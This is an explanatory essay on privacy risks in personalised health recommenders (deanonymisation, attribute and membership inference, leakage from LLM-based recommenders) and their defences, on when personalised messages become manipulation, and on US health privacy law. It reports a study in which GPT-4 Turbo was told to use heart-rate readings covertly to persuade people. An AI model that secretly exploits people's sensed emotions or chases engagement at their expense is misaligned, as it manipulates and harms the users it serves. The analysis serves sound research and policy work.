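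These numbers are small because few people share the same combination of tastes. If a wrong record has at most a one-in-ten chance of matching each fact the attacker knows, the expected number of wrong records that match all eight is at most 480,189 × 0.1⁸, or about 0.005. Rarely rated films helped most. In Narayanan and Shmatikov's scoring, a film rated by 100 people had two and a half times the weight of one rated by 100,000.

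The percentages come from simulated attacks that used facts taken from the records themselves. The researchers also found the records of some real people by matching them with public ratings on the Internet Movie Database, and these records revealed apparent political preferences.

A health service that published people's ratings of its quit-smoking messages would run a smaller risk, because hardly anyone posts such ratings elsewhere. Records of page visits are more dangerous, because a partner may know which evenings someone spent on the forum, and public comments show when the people who wrote them visited.

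Language models have since made it easier to identify people in anonymised data. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) repeated the Netflix exercise with AI agents and found that a strong agent could match the purpose-built attack, although the agents searched pools of only 1,000 subscribers, which is much easier than searching 480,189. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) matters more for support forums, because it describes a system that links pseudonymous accounts to people through what they write. In one demonstration, the researchers identified a participant in a published collection of interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. Removing usernames from a forum's posts before giving them to researchers would now be weak protection for its members.

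### Traits in the stored numbers

Attribute inference means working out something about a person that the data do not include. The user vectors that matrix factorisation produces can contain traces of such attributes.

Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, trained three recommenders on film ratings from 6,040 people, without using anyone's gender. They then trained a small neural network on the vectors and genders of 80 per cent of the people and used it to predict the gender of the rest. Its predictions were right 70 to 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For age, divided into three groups, they were right 57 to 62 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. On one set of music data, though, the age predictions were no better than chance, so how much leaks depends on the data.

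A classifier that was 75 per cent accurate would be of little use for identifying people with a rare illness, for the same reason that the search-history classifiers raised so many false alarms. If 0.5 per cent of users had the illness, only about 1.5 per cent of the people flagged would have it. A health site's vectors may reveal more about illness than film ratings reveal about gender, but none of these tests used health data.

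The attacker also needs a copy of the vectors and must know the trait for a good number of users. An employee or a thief might have both. But someone who can copy the vectors can often also copy the click-stream, and would then not need to infer anything. The risk is greater when a company shares vectors with a partner, believing they are anonymous.

### Did the model learn from this person?

Membership inference means finding out whether a model learned from a particular person's data. If a clinic trained a recommender only on patients with HIV, finding that it had learned from someone's data would reveal that they have HIV. For a general health app, the same finding would show only that the person had used the app. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems*, therefore distinguish attacks that test for a person from attacks that test for a single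 record, such as a treatment. In their example, a patient's treatment for HIV is more sensitive than treatment for flu.

Early attacks relied on recommenders suggesting items similar to a member's past choices but showing popular items to anyone they had not learned from. These attacks fail against hybrid recommenders, which can use age or occupation to personalise suggestions for newcomers too.

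Chi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference Recommendation based Membership Inference Attack against Hybrid-based Recommender Systems*, found a way round this. The attacker queries the recommender twice, once with the target's history and personal details and once with the details alone. He then turns the history and both sets of recommendations into vectors and calculates

ρ = (distance from the full recommendations to the history) ÷ (distance from the full recommendations to the details-only recommendations).

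If ρ is below 1, the attacker concludes that the recommender learned from this person. Suppose the history is at (3, 0), the full recommendations at (2, 0) and the details-only recommendations at (0, 2). The distances are 1 and 2.83, so ρ is 0.35 and he guesses "member".

On two sets of film ratings and two recommenders, this rule was right 75 to 93 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for older attacks. With the cut-off set to flag only 1 per cent of non-members, it caught between 56 and almost 100 per cent of members. Even at the top of that range, if only one in 100 of the people tested were members, about half of those flagged would be non-members.

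To carry out the attack, someone must already have the target's history, age, gender, occupation and postcode, and the service must let them submit these details. Someone who already knows everything Daniel read on the forum learns little more by discovering that the forum trained a model on it. The main exception is when membership of the training group is itself the secret, as in the HIV clinic.

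Recommenders built on language models can leak in another way, because some of them put other users' histories into the prompt as examples. In attacks described by He and colleagues, an attacker can work out from the pattern of recommendations whether a given person's history was in the prompt, even if no sentence mentions that person. Neither instructing the model to keep the examples private nor having a second program check its output reliably stopped these attacks.

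The forum's public lists are the most realistic weakness for a health service, because the colleague needed only a browser and a few facts about Daniel. A programme that texts each smoker privately has no such lists for an outsider to watch.

### Collecting less, and keeping it on the phone

The simplest defence is to make recommendations without using other people's behaviour. Calandrino and colleagues point out that a purely content-based recommender is immune to their attack, because Daniel's reading never affects what anyone else sees. This can make recommendations worse in shopping, but the loss in quality may be small in health. In the largest smoking trial, collaborative filtering helped no more people quit than rules did, and PERSPeCT's designers found that adding website visits to ratings did not improve its predictions.

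A forum that wants to keep its lists can make them less revealing. It can leave pages on HIV out of them, shorten them, or update rarely read pages only a few times a year, so that many people's visits take effect together. With such infrequent updates, though, a useful new page may take months to appear.

A service can also keep the data on the phone by having the app download a whole library of messages and choose among them. PERSPeCT's 261 messages, at 1,000 characters each, would take up about a quarter of a megabyte. This works well when rules choose the messages, but collaborative filtering needs data from many people.

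Federated learning is an attempt to have both. Each phone trains a copy of the recommender on its own data and sends back only the changes, which a server combines into a shared model. The changes still show which messages the phone trained on, although these include some the person never opened, which the phone adds as examples of what to avoid. He and colleagues describe an attack by Yuan and colleagues in which the server guesses which messages the person opened, trains its own copy on those guesses, and keeps the ones that best reproduce the phone's changes. The attack was right more than 90 per cent of the time.

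To reach that figure, the server had to know the proportion of unopened items, and the example given is four for every opened one. If the accuracy counts all items equally, guessing "unopened" every time would score 80 per cent at that ratio. Still, federated learning does not keep people's choices secret from a server that tries to infer them.

Phones can add random noise to the changes before sending them. In tests on federated recommenders, this made the attack up to 67 per cent less effective but reduced the accuracy of recommendations by 65 per cent. In one ordinary recommender, which stored everyone's data centrally, weakening an attack by 40 per cent reduced the system's performance by 90 per cent. With losses that large, a health service would do better to replace the recommender with rules.

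### Training the trait out of the vectors

RAID, Feng and colleagues' method, needs much less computation. It first trains the recommender normally, then groups users by the trait it is meant to hide. It calculates a compromise between the groups' distributions of vectors and pulls each group towards it, while continuing to train for good recommendations. Large groups move less than small ones, to limit the damage to recommendations. The compromise distribution must also stay spread out, because if everyone's vectors became alike, their recommendations would too.

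On the film data, this defence reduced the attacker's score for guessing gender to 50 per cent, no better than chance. Averaged over all the tests, it lowered two measures of recommendation quality by about 6 per cent, compared with about 59 per cent for adding noise to the finished vectors. With one recommender trained on a larger set of music data, the attacker still scored 64 per cent for gender, down from 73, although Feng and colleagues say that their defence leaves attackers doing no better than random guessing.

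A bigger difficulty for health is that RAID needs data on who has a trait before it can hide that trait. To remove HIV status from its vectors, the forum would first need a list of members with HIV, and that list would be far more dangerous than the vectors. It would also have to repeat the process for every other trait it wanted to protect.

### How much can one suspicion grow?

Differential privacy doesn't require anyone to list the sensitive traits. It limits how much a published result can depend on any one record. Let D be the forum's data with Daniel's visit to the HIV article and D′ the same data without it. M is the procedure that turns the data into public lists, including some random noise, and S is any set of lists it might produce. M is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

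Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection and usually more noise. δ (delta) is normally tiny and allows for rare failures.

Take ε = 1 and ignore δ. No set of lists can then be more than e, or about 2.72, times as likely with Daniel's visit as without it. Suppose that before looking at the lists, the colleague thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that Daniel read the article, which is odds of 1 to 99. By Bayes' rule, the lists can raise those odds to at most 2.72 to 99, which is a probability of

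2.72 ÷ (2.72 + 99) ≈ 0.027.

The colleague's suspicion can therefore rise from 1 per cent to at most about 2.7 per cent, however clever the analysis. The limit depends heavily on ε and on how suspicious the colleague was to begin with:

| Suspicion beforehand | Highest afterwards, ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 60% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 73% | 99.3% |

A service that advertises differential privacy without giving ε has therefore told its users very little. *What Are the Chances?* (2023) warns that this can become "privacy theater", in which people wrongly believe they are well protected. It also notes that non-experts struggle to understand the guarantee even when someone explains it.

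The protection also depends on what counts as one record, which in the example is a single visit. If Daniel reads three articles on HIV, the limits multiply to e³, or about 20, and a 1 per cent suspicion could rise to 17 per cent. Repeated publication has a similar effect. Thirty daily lists with ε = 1 each could add up to ε = 30 in the worst case, which is no protection. For such reasons, Calandrino and colleagues said in 2011 that building a differentially private recommender that updates continually was an open problem.

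Chi and colleagues tested their attack against added noise. On the smaller set of film ratings, the noise cut the attack's success rate against one recommender from 91 per cent to 80 per cent at ε = 1, 78 per cent at ε = 0.5 and 51 per cent at ε = 0.1. The first two results are higher than those values of ε should allow. If half the people tested were members and δ was negligible, no attack could be right more than 73 per cent of the time at ε = 1, or 62 per cent at ε = 0.5. The noise probably did not give each person the full protection implied by the stated ε, perhaps because it did not cover everything the attacker could use.

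Even a perfect guarantee covers only what someone could learn from Daniel's own data. Nissim and Wood (2017) describe differential privacy as masking any single person's contribution, including whether that person was in the data at all. It does not hide general patterns. If the forum publishes a finding that most people who ask about a certain drug have HIV, and Daniel asks about that drug in a public comment, the colleague can infer that he probably has HIV, even if the forum never used his data.

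### What the service still knows

Differentially private lists would protect Daniel from his colleague but not from the forum, which still has a log of when he opened the HIV article. The forum can use the log to choose his next message or the adverts he sees, and it can deliberately pass the log on, as Healthline did with its page titles. RAID has the same limit, since it changes the vectors but not the clicks they came from.

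Deleting Daniel's record doesn't automatically remove its influence from a model that has already learned from it. He et al. describe "unlearning" methods for removing that influence. One divides the users into groups and trains a separate model on each, so deleting one person's data requires retraining only that group's model. Smaller groups make this faster, but each model then learns from fewer people and recommends less well. Quicker methods adjust the finished model, but cannot guarantee that they remove all of the person's influence.

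Keeping the data on Daniel's phone protects him better, because the forum may never receive a record of what he read. But the app on his phone still has that record, and its designers decide how the app uses it. The app could send him an alarming message about treatment late at night, when he has been reading about symptoms, without any data leaving his phone.

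## When does a personalised health message become manipulation or unfair treatment?

An app that keeps all of John's data on his phone can still use that data to bypass his judgement. Whether a particular message manipulates him depends partly on what counts as manipulation, which philosophers and lawyers disagree about. Three invented messages show where their answers differ. In all three, John has a young daughter, and the makers of his quit-smoking app want him to set a date to quit.

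- **The weight message.** John has told the app that he wants to quit without gaining weight. It writes: "You asked for help with your weight. Here are three snacks for your first fortnight. Would you like to set a date?"
- **The late-night message.** The app estimates from John's typing and late hours that he is feeling low, a state in which he tends to agree to things. At 23:40 it writes: "Change one thing tonight. Set your quit date."
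- **The asthma message.** John has never mentioned a child, but he has been reading about childhood asthma, and the app infers that he is afraid for one. It writes: "Smoke can set off a child's asthma attack. How would you feel if it happened tonight?"

The three messages have the same aim, and nothing in them is false.

### Influence that stays hidden

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence over someone's decisions, and they distinguish it from persuasion and coercion. A manager who wants her sales team to work late persuades them if she explains that customers shop in the evening during summer, or offers overtime pay, because the team can weigh what she says and refuse. If she threatens to sack anyone who goes home, she coerces them, but they still know why they stayed. Manipulated people act on somebody else's reasons while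 believing that the decision is their own.

On this account, hiding the influence is enough to make it manipulation. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, which can be a bias, an emotion or a desire, so they don't have to lie. Fitting the influence to one person makes it more effective and more worrying. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) defines online manipulation more narrowly, by including the exploitation of weaknesses in the definition. A sender who hid a harmless reason would not be manipulating anyone under that definition.

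Susser and colleagues give an example close to health promotion. A woman who worries about her weight plans to spend the evening drinking, although she agrees that she shouldn't. Her friends know this and post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. She reads them and stays sober. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation, even though the articles are accurate and the result is what she wanted, because her friends planned her change of mind without her knowledge. If other friends parade martinis in front of her, they tempt her but do not manipulate her, because she can see what they are doing.

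By this test, the weight message is fine because it refers to a goal that John supplied. The late-night message is manipulative because John can't see why it arrived at 23:40. In a similar case, an Australian newspaper reported in May 2017 on a leaked Facebook document about identifying moments when users as young as 14 felt "stressed", "anxious" or "a failure". Susser and colleagues regard advertising timed to such moments as clearly manipulative. Facebook said that the report was misleading and that it did not offer the feature for targeting adverts.

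The asthma message is more interesting because the same words would be acceptable on a poster. Anyone who saw the poster could guess that a health agency was trying to frighten parents out of smoking. But John may wrongly assume that the app sends everybody the same warning.

This reasoning answers an objection from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who thinks hiddenness is too hard to define. For example, it is unclear whether a cigarette packet would have to explain the psychology of disgust before its pictures stopped being manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply that people have reliable assumptions about why they are shown things, and that an influence is hidden when it violates those assumptions. This reply works well for cigarette packets but less well for apps, because people's assumptions about apps are changing. If everyone came to expect apps to read their moods, the late-night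 message would no longer count as hidden, even though the message itself would be no better. A stricter test would require that John could tell roughly why he got this message, not just that apps do such things.

### Influence that bypasses reflection

Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, proposes a different test, under which an influence is manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. He draws on psychologists' distinction between the fast, automatic System 1, driven by habit and feeling, and the slow, calculating System 2. Manipulators often target System 1 and try to keep people from using System 2. In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, Sunstein more bluntly calls manipulation trickery that stops people from deliberating.

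Without the word "sufficiently", a friend's cheerful tone of voice would be manipulation under the definition, and so would a vivid campaign against texting while driving. The word makes manipulation a matter of degree, so two reasonable people can apply the definition to the same message and disagree.

Sunstein gives the example of officials telling people that their risk of dying from heart disease will triple unless they change a habit. If the risk rises from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000, the statement is true but much more alarming than such a small increase warrants. Sunstein considers it mildly manipulative, but says it might still be justified if it saved enough lives.

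The weight message also passes this test, because it gives John something to consider and asks him a question. The late-night message asks for a commitment when he is least able to think it over. It would be much less troubling if it offered a breathing exercise or let him confirm the date in the morning. The first sentence of the asthma message gives information, but the second only presses him to answer while he is frightened. The message would give him something to weigh if it included the size of the risk and how much quitting would reduce it.

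The two accounts lead to different judgements when the app explains why it sent a message. Suppose it adds, "You are seeing this because you have been reading about childhood asthma." The influence is no longer hidden, so Susser and colleagues would have little left to object to. Sunstein could still object, because the message is just as alarming as before. In the opposite case, the app sends John a balanced leaflet on asthma that gives him plenty to reflect on, but the reason for sending it is hidden.

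Barnhill (2016) questions whether a lack of reflection is the problem. Sunstein credits her with the objection that some reactions are properly automatic. A father doesn't need to deliberate about whether to fear for his daughter. The asthma message seems wrong because it could make him more afraid than the facts warrant, particularly if she doesn't have asthma. The philosopher Robert Noggle builds on this idea by defining manipulators as people who push beliefs, desires or emotions away from what they ideally should be, such as a fear that fits the danger. Susser and colleagues object that this definition would also make the friends with the martinis manipulators.

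### Nudges that keep adjusting

These accounts apply to one influence at a time, whereas Yeung (2016), in *'Hypernudge'*, considers the system that keeps influencing people. She starts from the nudge, which the economist Richard Thaler and Sunstein define as a feature of the setting in which people choose that predictably changes their behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. For example, a cafeteria nudges its customers by putting fruit in front of the chocolate cake.

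Yeung compares a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump slows every vehicle in the same way, including ambulances. Google Maps suggests a route and, if the driver ignores it, works out another from her new position and the current traffic. Yeung calls a nudge that uses data to adjust in this way a hypernudge. A hypernudge has three feedback loops. The system changes what each person sees in response to what that person does. It also sends data back to its designers, who may use it for something else, and adjusts the choices it offers everyone in response to trends across the population.

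If John ignores the late-night message, the app can try again at seven in the morning, then switch to the asthma message. It also uses his response when choosing what to send other fathers. Even if no single message is very persuasive, the app can keep trying until one works on him.

The idea explains how repeated small influences might add up, but not which ones are good or bad. The weight message could come from the same system, and Google Maps takes the driver where she has asked to go. Yeung objects specifically to bad motives, the exploitation of mental shortcuts and algorithms that outsiders can't inspect. She also calls hypernudges extremely powerful, but in 2016 that was more a prediction than a finding. In the StayWell trial, 60 days of automatic adjustment did not clearly improve people's mental health more than random tips did.

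| Account | Weight message | Late-night message | Asthma message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | Acceptable | Manipulative, because the timing is hidden | Manipulative if John can't tell why he got it |
| Sunstein | Acceptable | Manipulative to a degree that depends on what it asks for | Manipulative if it alarms him more than it informs him |
| Yeung | Acceptable if the goal stays John's | Troubling, because the system learns when he gives in | Troubling, because the system learns what frightens him |

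### Why influence people individually at all?

Nobody can present information without influencing the reader. Koene, Perez Vallejos and colleagues, in *Ethics of personalized information filtering*, point out that people choose the first items on a list more often than later ones, and that not everything can come first. They see nothing wrong with this influence if users know the ranking criteria and agree to them. Sunstein makes a similar point about default options, since every form has to assume some answer when a person leaves a box blank.

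Generic campaigns also persuade people, often by frightening them. *Tips From Former Smokers* showed harrowing stories to millions of viewers who had not asked to see them, and its supporters count the extra calls to the quitline as a success. Someone who accepts that campaign but rejects the asthma message has to explain why using John's data is worse.

Personalisation can also be defended as a form of respect. Susser and colleagues say that a persuader treats people as having aims of their own and shows them how to reach them. A broadcaster who knows nothing about John can only guess at his aims, whereas the weight message starts from what he said. It also spares him appeals that mean nothing to him. Personalisation can be kinder as well as more relevant, as when an app stops sending pregnancy advice to a woman who has told it about a miscarriage, an exception that a mass campaign can't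 make.

Personalised messages could also save lives. If they helped one more smoker in every 100 to quit than general advice did, a programme reaching a million smokers would lead 10,000 more people to quit. Anyone who rejected such a programme on principle would have to justify that decision to those people and their families. Sunstein argues similarly that there is a great deal to be said for graphic warnings on cigarette packets if they save many lives that plain facts would not. He also thinks it would be "fussy and stern" to try to eliminate all manipulation, since it is common in friendships, families and romance and often does little harm.

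This argument is serious, but it supports some messages better than others. It assumes a benefit of one in 100, and the trials have not consistently found even that much over good general advice. To defend the late-night or asthma message this way, its sender would need evidence that it leads people to quit who would not have quit with the weight message.

### What John never agreed to

One answer to the comparison with mass campaigns is that everyone, including John, can see what a poster is for. If it exaggerates, a doctor who walks past can complain. Only John sees the asthma message, and he doesn't know enough about it to object.

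Yeung gives several reasons why the app's makers can't defend themselves just by saying that he accepted their terms. She cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy one meets online would take 244 hours a year. Complete policies overwhelm readers, but shortening them enough to be read leaves out what matters. Companies also find new uses for data after they collect it, so they can't describe those uses beforehand. Most importantly, permission to process people's data doesn't include permission to deceive them. Yeung imagines a cafeteria with a sign at the door explaining that it has put the healthier food in front so that customers will choose it. The sign would remove the manipulation but probably weaken the nudge too. If a message stops working once people know how it works, that is a good reason to suspect that it is manipulative.

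Showing John why he received a message would also let him correct mistakes. He may have been reading about asthma because his nephew has it, and he could then point this out in the app.

The most distinctive reply is that personalisation lets a sender test messages on a model of each recipient. Koene and colleagues point out that a sender could find someone's weaknesses by using the model behind that person's profile to predict responses to different options. In John's case, the sender might write 500 messages and have the model score how likely each is to make him set a date. If the ten highest scores all go to messages about a sick child, the sender has found his weak point without asking him anything or needing to understand why those messages score well. A mass campaigner can test posters on a focus group but has no model of each passer-by to test them on.

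Koene and colleagues admit that no perfect model of this kind exists, and the "digital twins" of young smokers were far from perfect. But a sender who only wants a better-than-average guess doesn't need a perfect model. A conscientious health service would use the same method to screen drafts for messages that might upset people, but it would be trying to raise a different score.

In their paper on filtering, Koene and colleagues add that personalisation may make people less careful. When adverts matched readers only roughly, readers could usually tell that someone was selling something, and they stayed critical. As the match improves, they have fewer reminders of this. This claim conflicts with the elaboration likelihood model, which predicts that people think harder about what seems relevant to them. Koene and colleagues do not test their claim. Both effects could be real, since a relevant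 message might get John to think hard about asthma without considering who sent it.

### Does a good result excuse the method?

In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, Sunstein recommends separating the questions of what manipulation is, what is wrong with it and when it might be justified anyway. Otherwise it is easy to conclude that a message that saves lives can't be manipulative. In his later book, *Manipulation*, he accepts that a doctor might be right to manipulate a patient to protect her from a serious risk. Susser and colleagues agree that manipulation can be justified, for instance to rescue a kidnapping victim, but insist that it still does harm, which the benefit has to outweigh.

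Sunstein grants that if welfare is all that matters, a manipulative sender who knew everything about John, cared only about his welfare and never made mistakes would deserve praise. Real senders have their own interests and know much less. The app may know what John reads but not that he has just started treatment for anxiety. A sender with good reasons can also usually state them, so choosing to manipulate is itself a reason for suspicion. Emergencies are an exception, but quitting smoking is rarely urgent enough to rule out an explanation.

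Consent given beforehand is a better excuse. Sunstein imagines an alcoholic who tells his wife to use any technique she can think of, including manipulation. John could likewise tick a box labelled "You may write to me when you think I am low, and you may be harsh." The late-night message would then be part of his own plan. Sunstein thinks this kind of individual consent can justify manipulation, but that openness about the method or a democratic vote cannot. He also warns against inferring consent too readily. John's wish to quit doesn't show that he would agree to every way of making him quit.

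People's later approval of a message is weaker evidence than it seems that the message was acceptable. Suppose 1,000 parents get the asthma message, 30 quit, and 200 lie awake worrying. A year later, the 30 may well be grateful, but some of them would have quit anyway, and nobody has asked the 200. To count for much, the approval would also have to cover the method. Sunstein suggests that people who have been manipulated often feel justifiably betrayed once they learn the truth. So the app's makers could show people a full record of how it chose their messages, including the guesses about their moods and children, and then ask whether they minded. If John said he didn't, that would be some sign that he would have agreed at the start, but he would still have had no chance to refuse.

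The sender's role also matters. People know that a car advert is meant to sell a car, and Sunstein thinks they judge it by looser standards for that reason. From a clinic, they expect information. If an app looks like part of a health service but makes its money from nicotine gum, users will trust it as they would a nurse, even though its makers have a commercial motive for messaging them.

### A chatbot that read heart rates

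Unlike a profile, which changes slowly, sensors can report on a person's body from one sentence of a conversation to the next. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it secretly receives these readings.

Twenty-four people aged 18 to 40 wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI language model, which argued against an opinion the person held on a subject such as education or social media. In two of the conversations, the model received figures on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during the last turn, along with instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. In the other two, it received neither. The headset looked and felt the same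 throughout, and participants learned about the sensing only after the second conversation.

| | Sensing on | Sensing off |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness before people knew (1 to 7) | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| Conversations that moved opinion towards the chatbot | 25 of 47 | 12 of 46 |
| Replies containing a question mark | 68% | 92% |

Before disclosure, people rated the sensing chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive (95 per cent confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Over all four conversations, opinions also shifted 0.57 points further towards the chatbot when it used sensing (0.06 to 1.07). These differences are large for such a small change to the software.

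The experiment doesn't show that the body signals caused these effects. The sensing chatbot had both the readings and an instruction to adapt its tone, while the other chatbot had neither. The instruction alone might have made it more assertive, which would fit with its asking fewer questions. A third version, with the same instruction but another person's heart rate, would have separated the effect of the readings from that of the instruction. Wei and colleagues did compare such combinations in a preliminary test with judges. The judges noticed adaptation to emotion in nearly every reply when the model had both the signals and the instruction, but in only 15 per cent when it had the instruction alone. That test measured how the replies read, but not whether they persuaded anyone or whether the model had identified people's emotions correctly.

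Telling people about a chatbot's sensing may make them rate it as less persuasive without protecting them from its influence. After disclosure, the sensing chatbot's advantage in persuasiveness ratings shrank to 0.33 points, which could be chance, but opinions moved towards the chatbot about as much as before. One participant who knew about the sensing still said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." However, disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity could also explain the lower ratings. With 24 people, the study could easily have missed a real change in how far opinions moved.

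None of the conversations was about participants' own health, and the researchers measured opinions only immediately afterwards. An ethics committee had approved the deception, limited it to two conversations and required the researchers to explain everything at the end. A fitness watch collects some of the same signals all day, so a health app could try something similar on people worried about their hearts.

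### Harm that nobody planned

Each message so far has come from a sender with a plan. Susser and colleagues think manipulation requires such a plan, because people expect accidents and hidden causes to affect their lives but don't expect someone to interfere secretly. Yet a system can produce the asthma message without such a plan if its designers reward it for the wrong thing.

Suppose the app learns from whether people open its messages, because opening is easy to measure and quitting is not. It tries two messages, each on 1,000 parents who smoke:

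| Message | Opened it | Set a quit date |
|---|---|---|
| Calm advice | 100 | 10 |
| Asthma warning | 180 | 6 |

A system that maximises opens will switch to the warning, even though it leads fewer parents to set a date. It then counts each open as a sign of interest, so it sends more warnings to frightened parents and starts sending them to people with similar records. Within a month, some could be receiving one every night, although nobody at the company decided to frighten them. Ratings can also mislead, by favouring pleasant messages that don't help.

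Sunstein's first example of possible manipulation is a social media feed run by an AI that learns which videos each user will click and whose only goal is to keep them watching. Some users, many of them teenagers, seem to become addicted. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he says this power to hold people's attention for hours is a reason to rethink manipulation. Ranking has so much influence because people see only a fraction of the posts available to them. Yeung cites one account in which the average Facebook user had access to about 1,500 posts a day and looked at 300.

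Researchers have checked for such drift by setting up test accounts and recording what platforms recommend. In a 2021 audit of Amazon, Prerna Juneja and Tanushree Mitra found that about a tenth of the search results they collected on vaccines promoted health misinformation. Amazon then recommended more of these products to accounts that had clicked on them than to accounts that had clicked on neutral or debunking products. A click does not show whether a shopper believes a book's claims or is checking what a relative has been reading.

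In December 2022 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported on new TikTok accounts it had set up with a stated age of 13. The group used the accounts to pause on and like videos about body image and mental health. TikTok recommended suicide-related content within three minutes and eating disorder content within eight. The company replied that the accounts' activity did not resemble that of real people, and that the group had not separated harmful videos from positive ones, such as stories of recovery.

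Both points have some merit. A video about recovery might help a teenager, and few users "like" everything on one subject. But a girl who is developing an eating disorder, the kind of user the audit was about, might behave much as the test accounts did. Audits of this kind show how quickly a platform responds to a signal, but not how many teenagers see the same videos or how the videos affect them.

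Whether such a feed manipulates anyone depends on the definition. Susser and colleagues would not call it manipulation, at least at first, because the company did not plan to hide anything. That excuse gets weaker once the company has read an audit and left the system unchanged. The company's intent hardly matters to a frightened parent or an ill teenager, which is a reason to judge these systems by whether their makers took care as well as by what they intended.

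### Who gets which message?

A message can be honest, open and harmless to its reader and still be unfair to somebody who never gets it. The World Health Organization (WHO) raised this in its guidance on AI and health, in a passage on micro-targeting quoted in Privacy International's *Our analysis of the WHO report*. The WHO warns that the process is opaque and that people may have no indication of why a message reached them. It also warns that people no longer have equal access to information, which may change public debate, and that governments or companies that use micro-targeting badly can exclude people or discriminate against them.

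Access can become unequal even when every message is good. Suppose a health service can afford 1,000 phone calls from a counsellor. Among office workers, 12 calls in every 100 lead someone to quit, and among night-shift cleaners, who are harder to reach, six do. A system set to maximise quitting will give every call to the office workers, and 120 people will quit. Splitting the calls equally would reduce that to 90. The extra 30 people matter, but the cleaners get no calls and won't know that help was available. *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022), the International Telecommunication Union's edition of the WHO guidance, includes both human well-being and equity among its six principles. Here the two conflict and a person has to choose between them, so designers who tell the system only to maximise quitting have made that choice without discussing it.

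Personalised messages weaken public debate because people can't compare messages they never see. If an agency told young women about a vaccine's benefits and older men only about its side effects, each group might think it had heard the whole story. If a newspaper printed both messages, readers would soon ask why they differed.

Fairness doesn't require identical messages, though. A campaign about cervical screening rightly leaves men out, and a group with a higher risk may need more information than others. Banning the use of sensitive categories can also exclude people. Facebook's restrictions, for example, closed off a way of reaching young gay and bisexual men about vaccination. When judging fairness, it is useful to ask whether the people left out lose something they need.

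Mistakes also affect some groups more than others. The model that guessed traits from ChatGPT histories often mistook women for men and older people for younger ones, so a messaging service built on it would send unsuitable messages to women and older people far more often than to young men. The ITU edition discusses similar failures elsewhere in medicine, including systems for detecting skin cancer that exclude people of colour.

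A wrong label can also hurt the person it is applied to. If Daniel sees an advert for HIV treatment, he and anyone looking over his shoulder can tell that some company thinks he has HIV. A partner or an employer may believe the label, so it can harm him even if it is false. A correct label can still be insulting, for example when a woman opens an app for help with sleep and finds that it has classed her as "obese".

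Some evidence suggests that people come to believe such labels. In 2016 Christopher Summers, Robert Smith and Rebecca Walker Reczek reported four studies of adverts that people believed a company had chosen based on their browsing. Participants changed their view of themselves to match what the advert implied about them, which affected what they wanted to buy. This happened only when the label was plausibly connected to something they had done. A wildly wrong guess may therefore do little damage to how people see themselves, while a partly right one, such as a message about depression sent to someone who has slept badly for a week, could do more. However, those studies concerned shopping, and the main trials of personalised health messages measured cigarettes, steps and ratings but not whether participants felt ashamed.

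## What does the law require, and which safeguards help?

A message can shame John, or frighten him late at night, without breaking any law. Most of the rules concern the data behind the message, and they depend on who runs the service and where its users live. For example, a private company might run a chatbot that helps people quit smoking. It keeps a profile of each user, including guesses about moods and illnesses, and uses it to choose what to say. To find new customers, the company also sends some of this information to advertisers.

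### Why American medical privacy law misses most apps

HIPAA binds health care providers, insurers, the clearinghouses that process insurance claims, and the contractors that any of these hire. It covers what John types into the chatbot if his hospital hires the company to offer it to patients, but not if he downloads the same chatbot from an app store, because the company is then not working for any of these bodies.

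The US health department published a new HIPAA privacy rule on 19 November 2026, which takes effect in January 2027. According to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by Congress's watchdog, the rule is meant to remove obstacles to coordinating care and to patients' access to their own records. It won't bring the app-store chatbot under HIPAA, because Congress decided which organisations the law covers.

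### A breach without a hacker

The *Health Breach Notification Rule* of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, covers companies outside HIPAA. Under the rule, amended in 2024, a company that keeps personal health records must tell its users and the FTC about a breach. It must also tell the news media if the breach affects at least 500 residents of a state. A breach can be a hack or the company's own decision to share health information without the user's authorisation. If the chatbot's owner sent John's worries about asthma to an advertising company without his permission, it would have to write and tell him, which few companies want to do. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC Finalizes Expansion of Health Breach Notification Rule's Broad Applicability* (2024), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the FTC has essentially turned a notification rule into a privacy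 rule as well.

The rule covers only records that can draw information from more than one source. The FTC's example is a blood sugar app that combines the levels a user types in with dates from the phone's calendar. A chatbot that also reads John's step count would probably be covered, but one that receives only what he types might not be, even though his conversations could reveal far more than his steps.

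It is also unclear exactly what counts as permission. Carlton Fields' *4 Tips for Health Tech Apps* notes that the FTC chose not to define "authorization" and called it a question of fact in each case. The agency has said since 2009 that disclosures buried in a long privacy policy don't give people a meaningful choice, so the chatbot's owner can't rely on its terms of service.

The FTC could enforce the rule from February 2010 but did not bring its first case until 13 years later, against GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescriptions. GoodRx paid $1.5 million over allegations that it gave Facebook and Google details of users' medicines and conditions after promising not to. In the second case, the maker of Premom, an ovulation-tracking app, paid $100,000.

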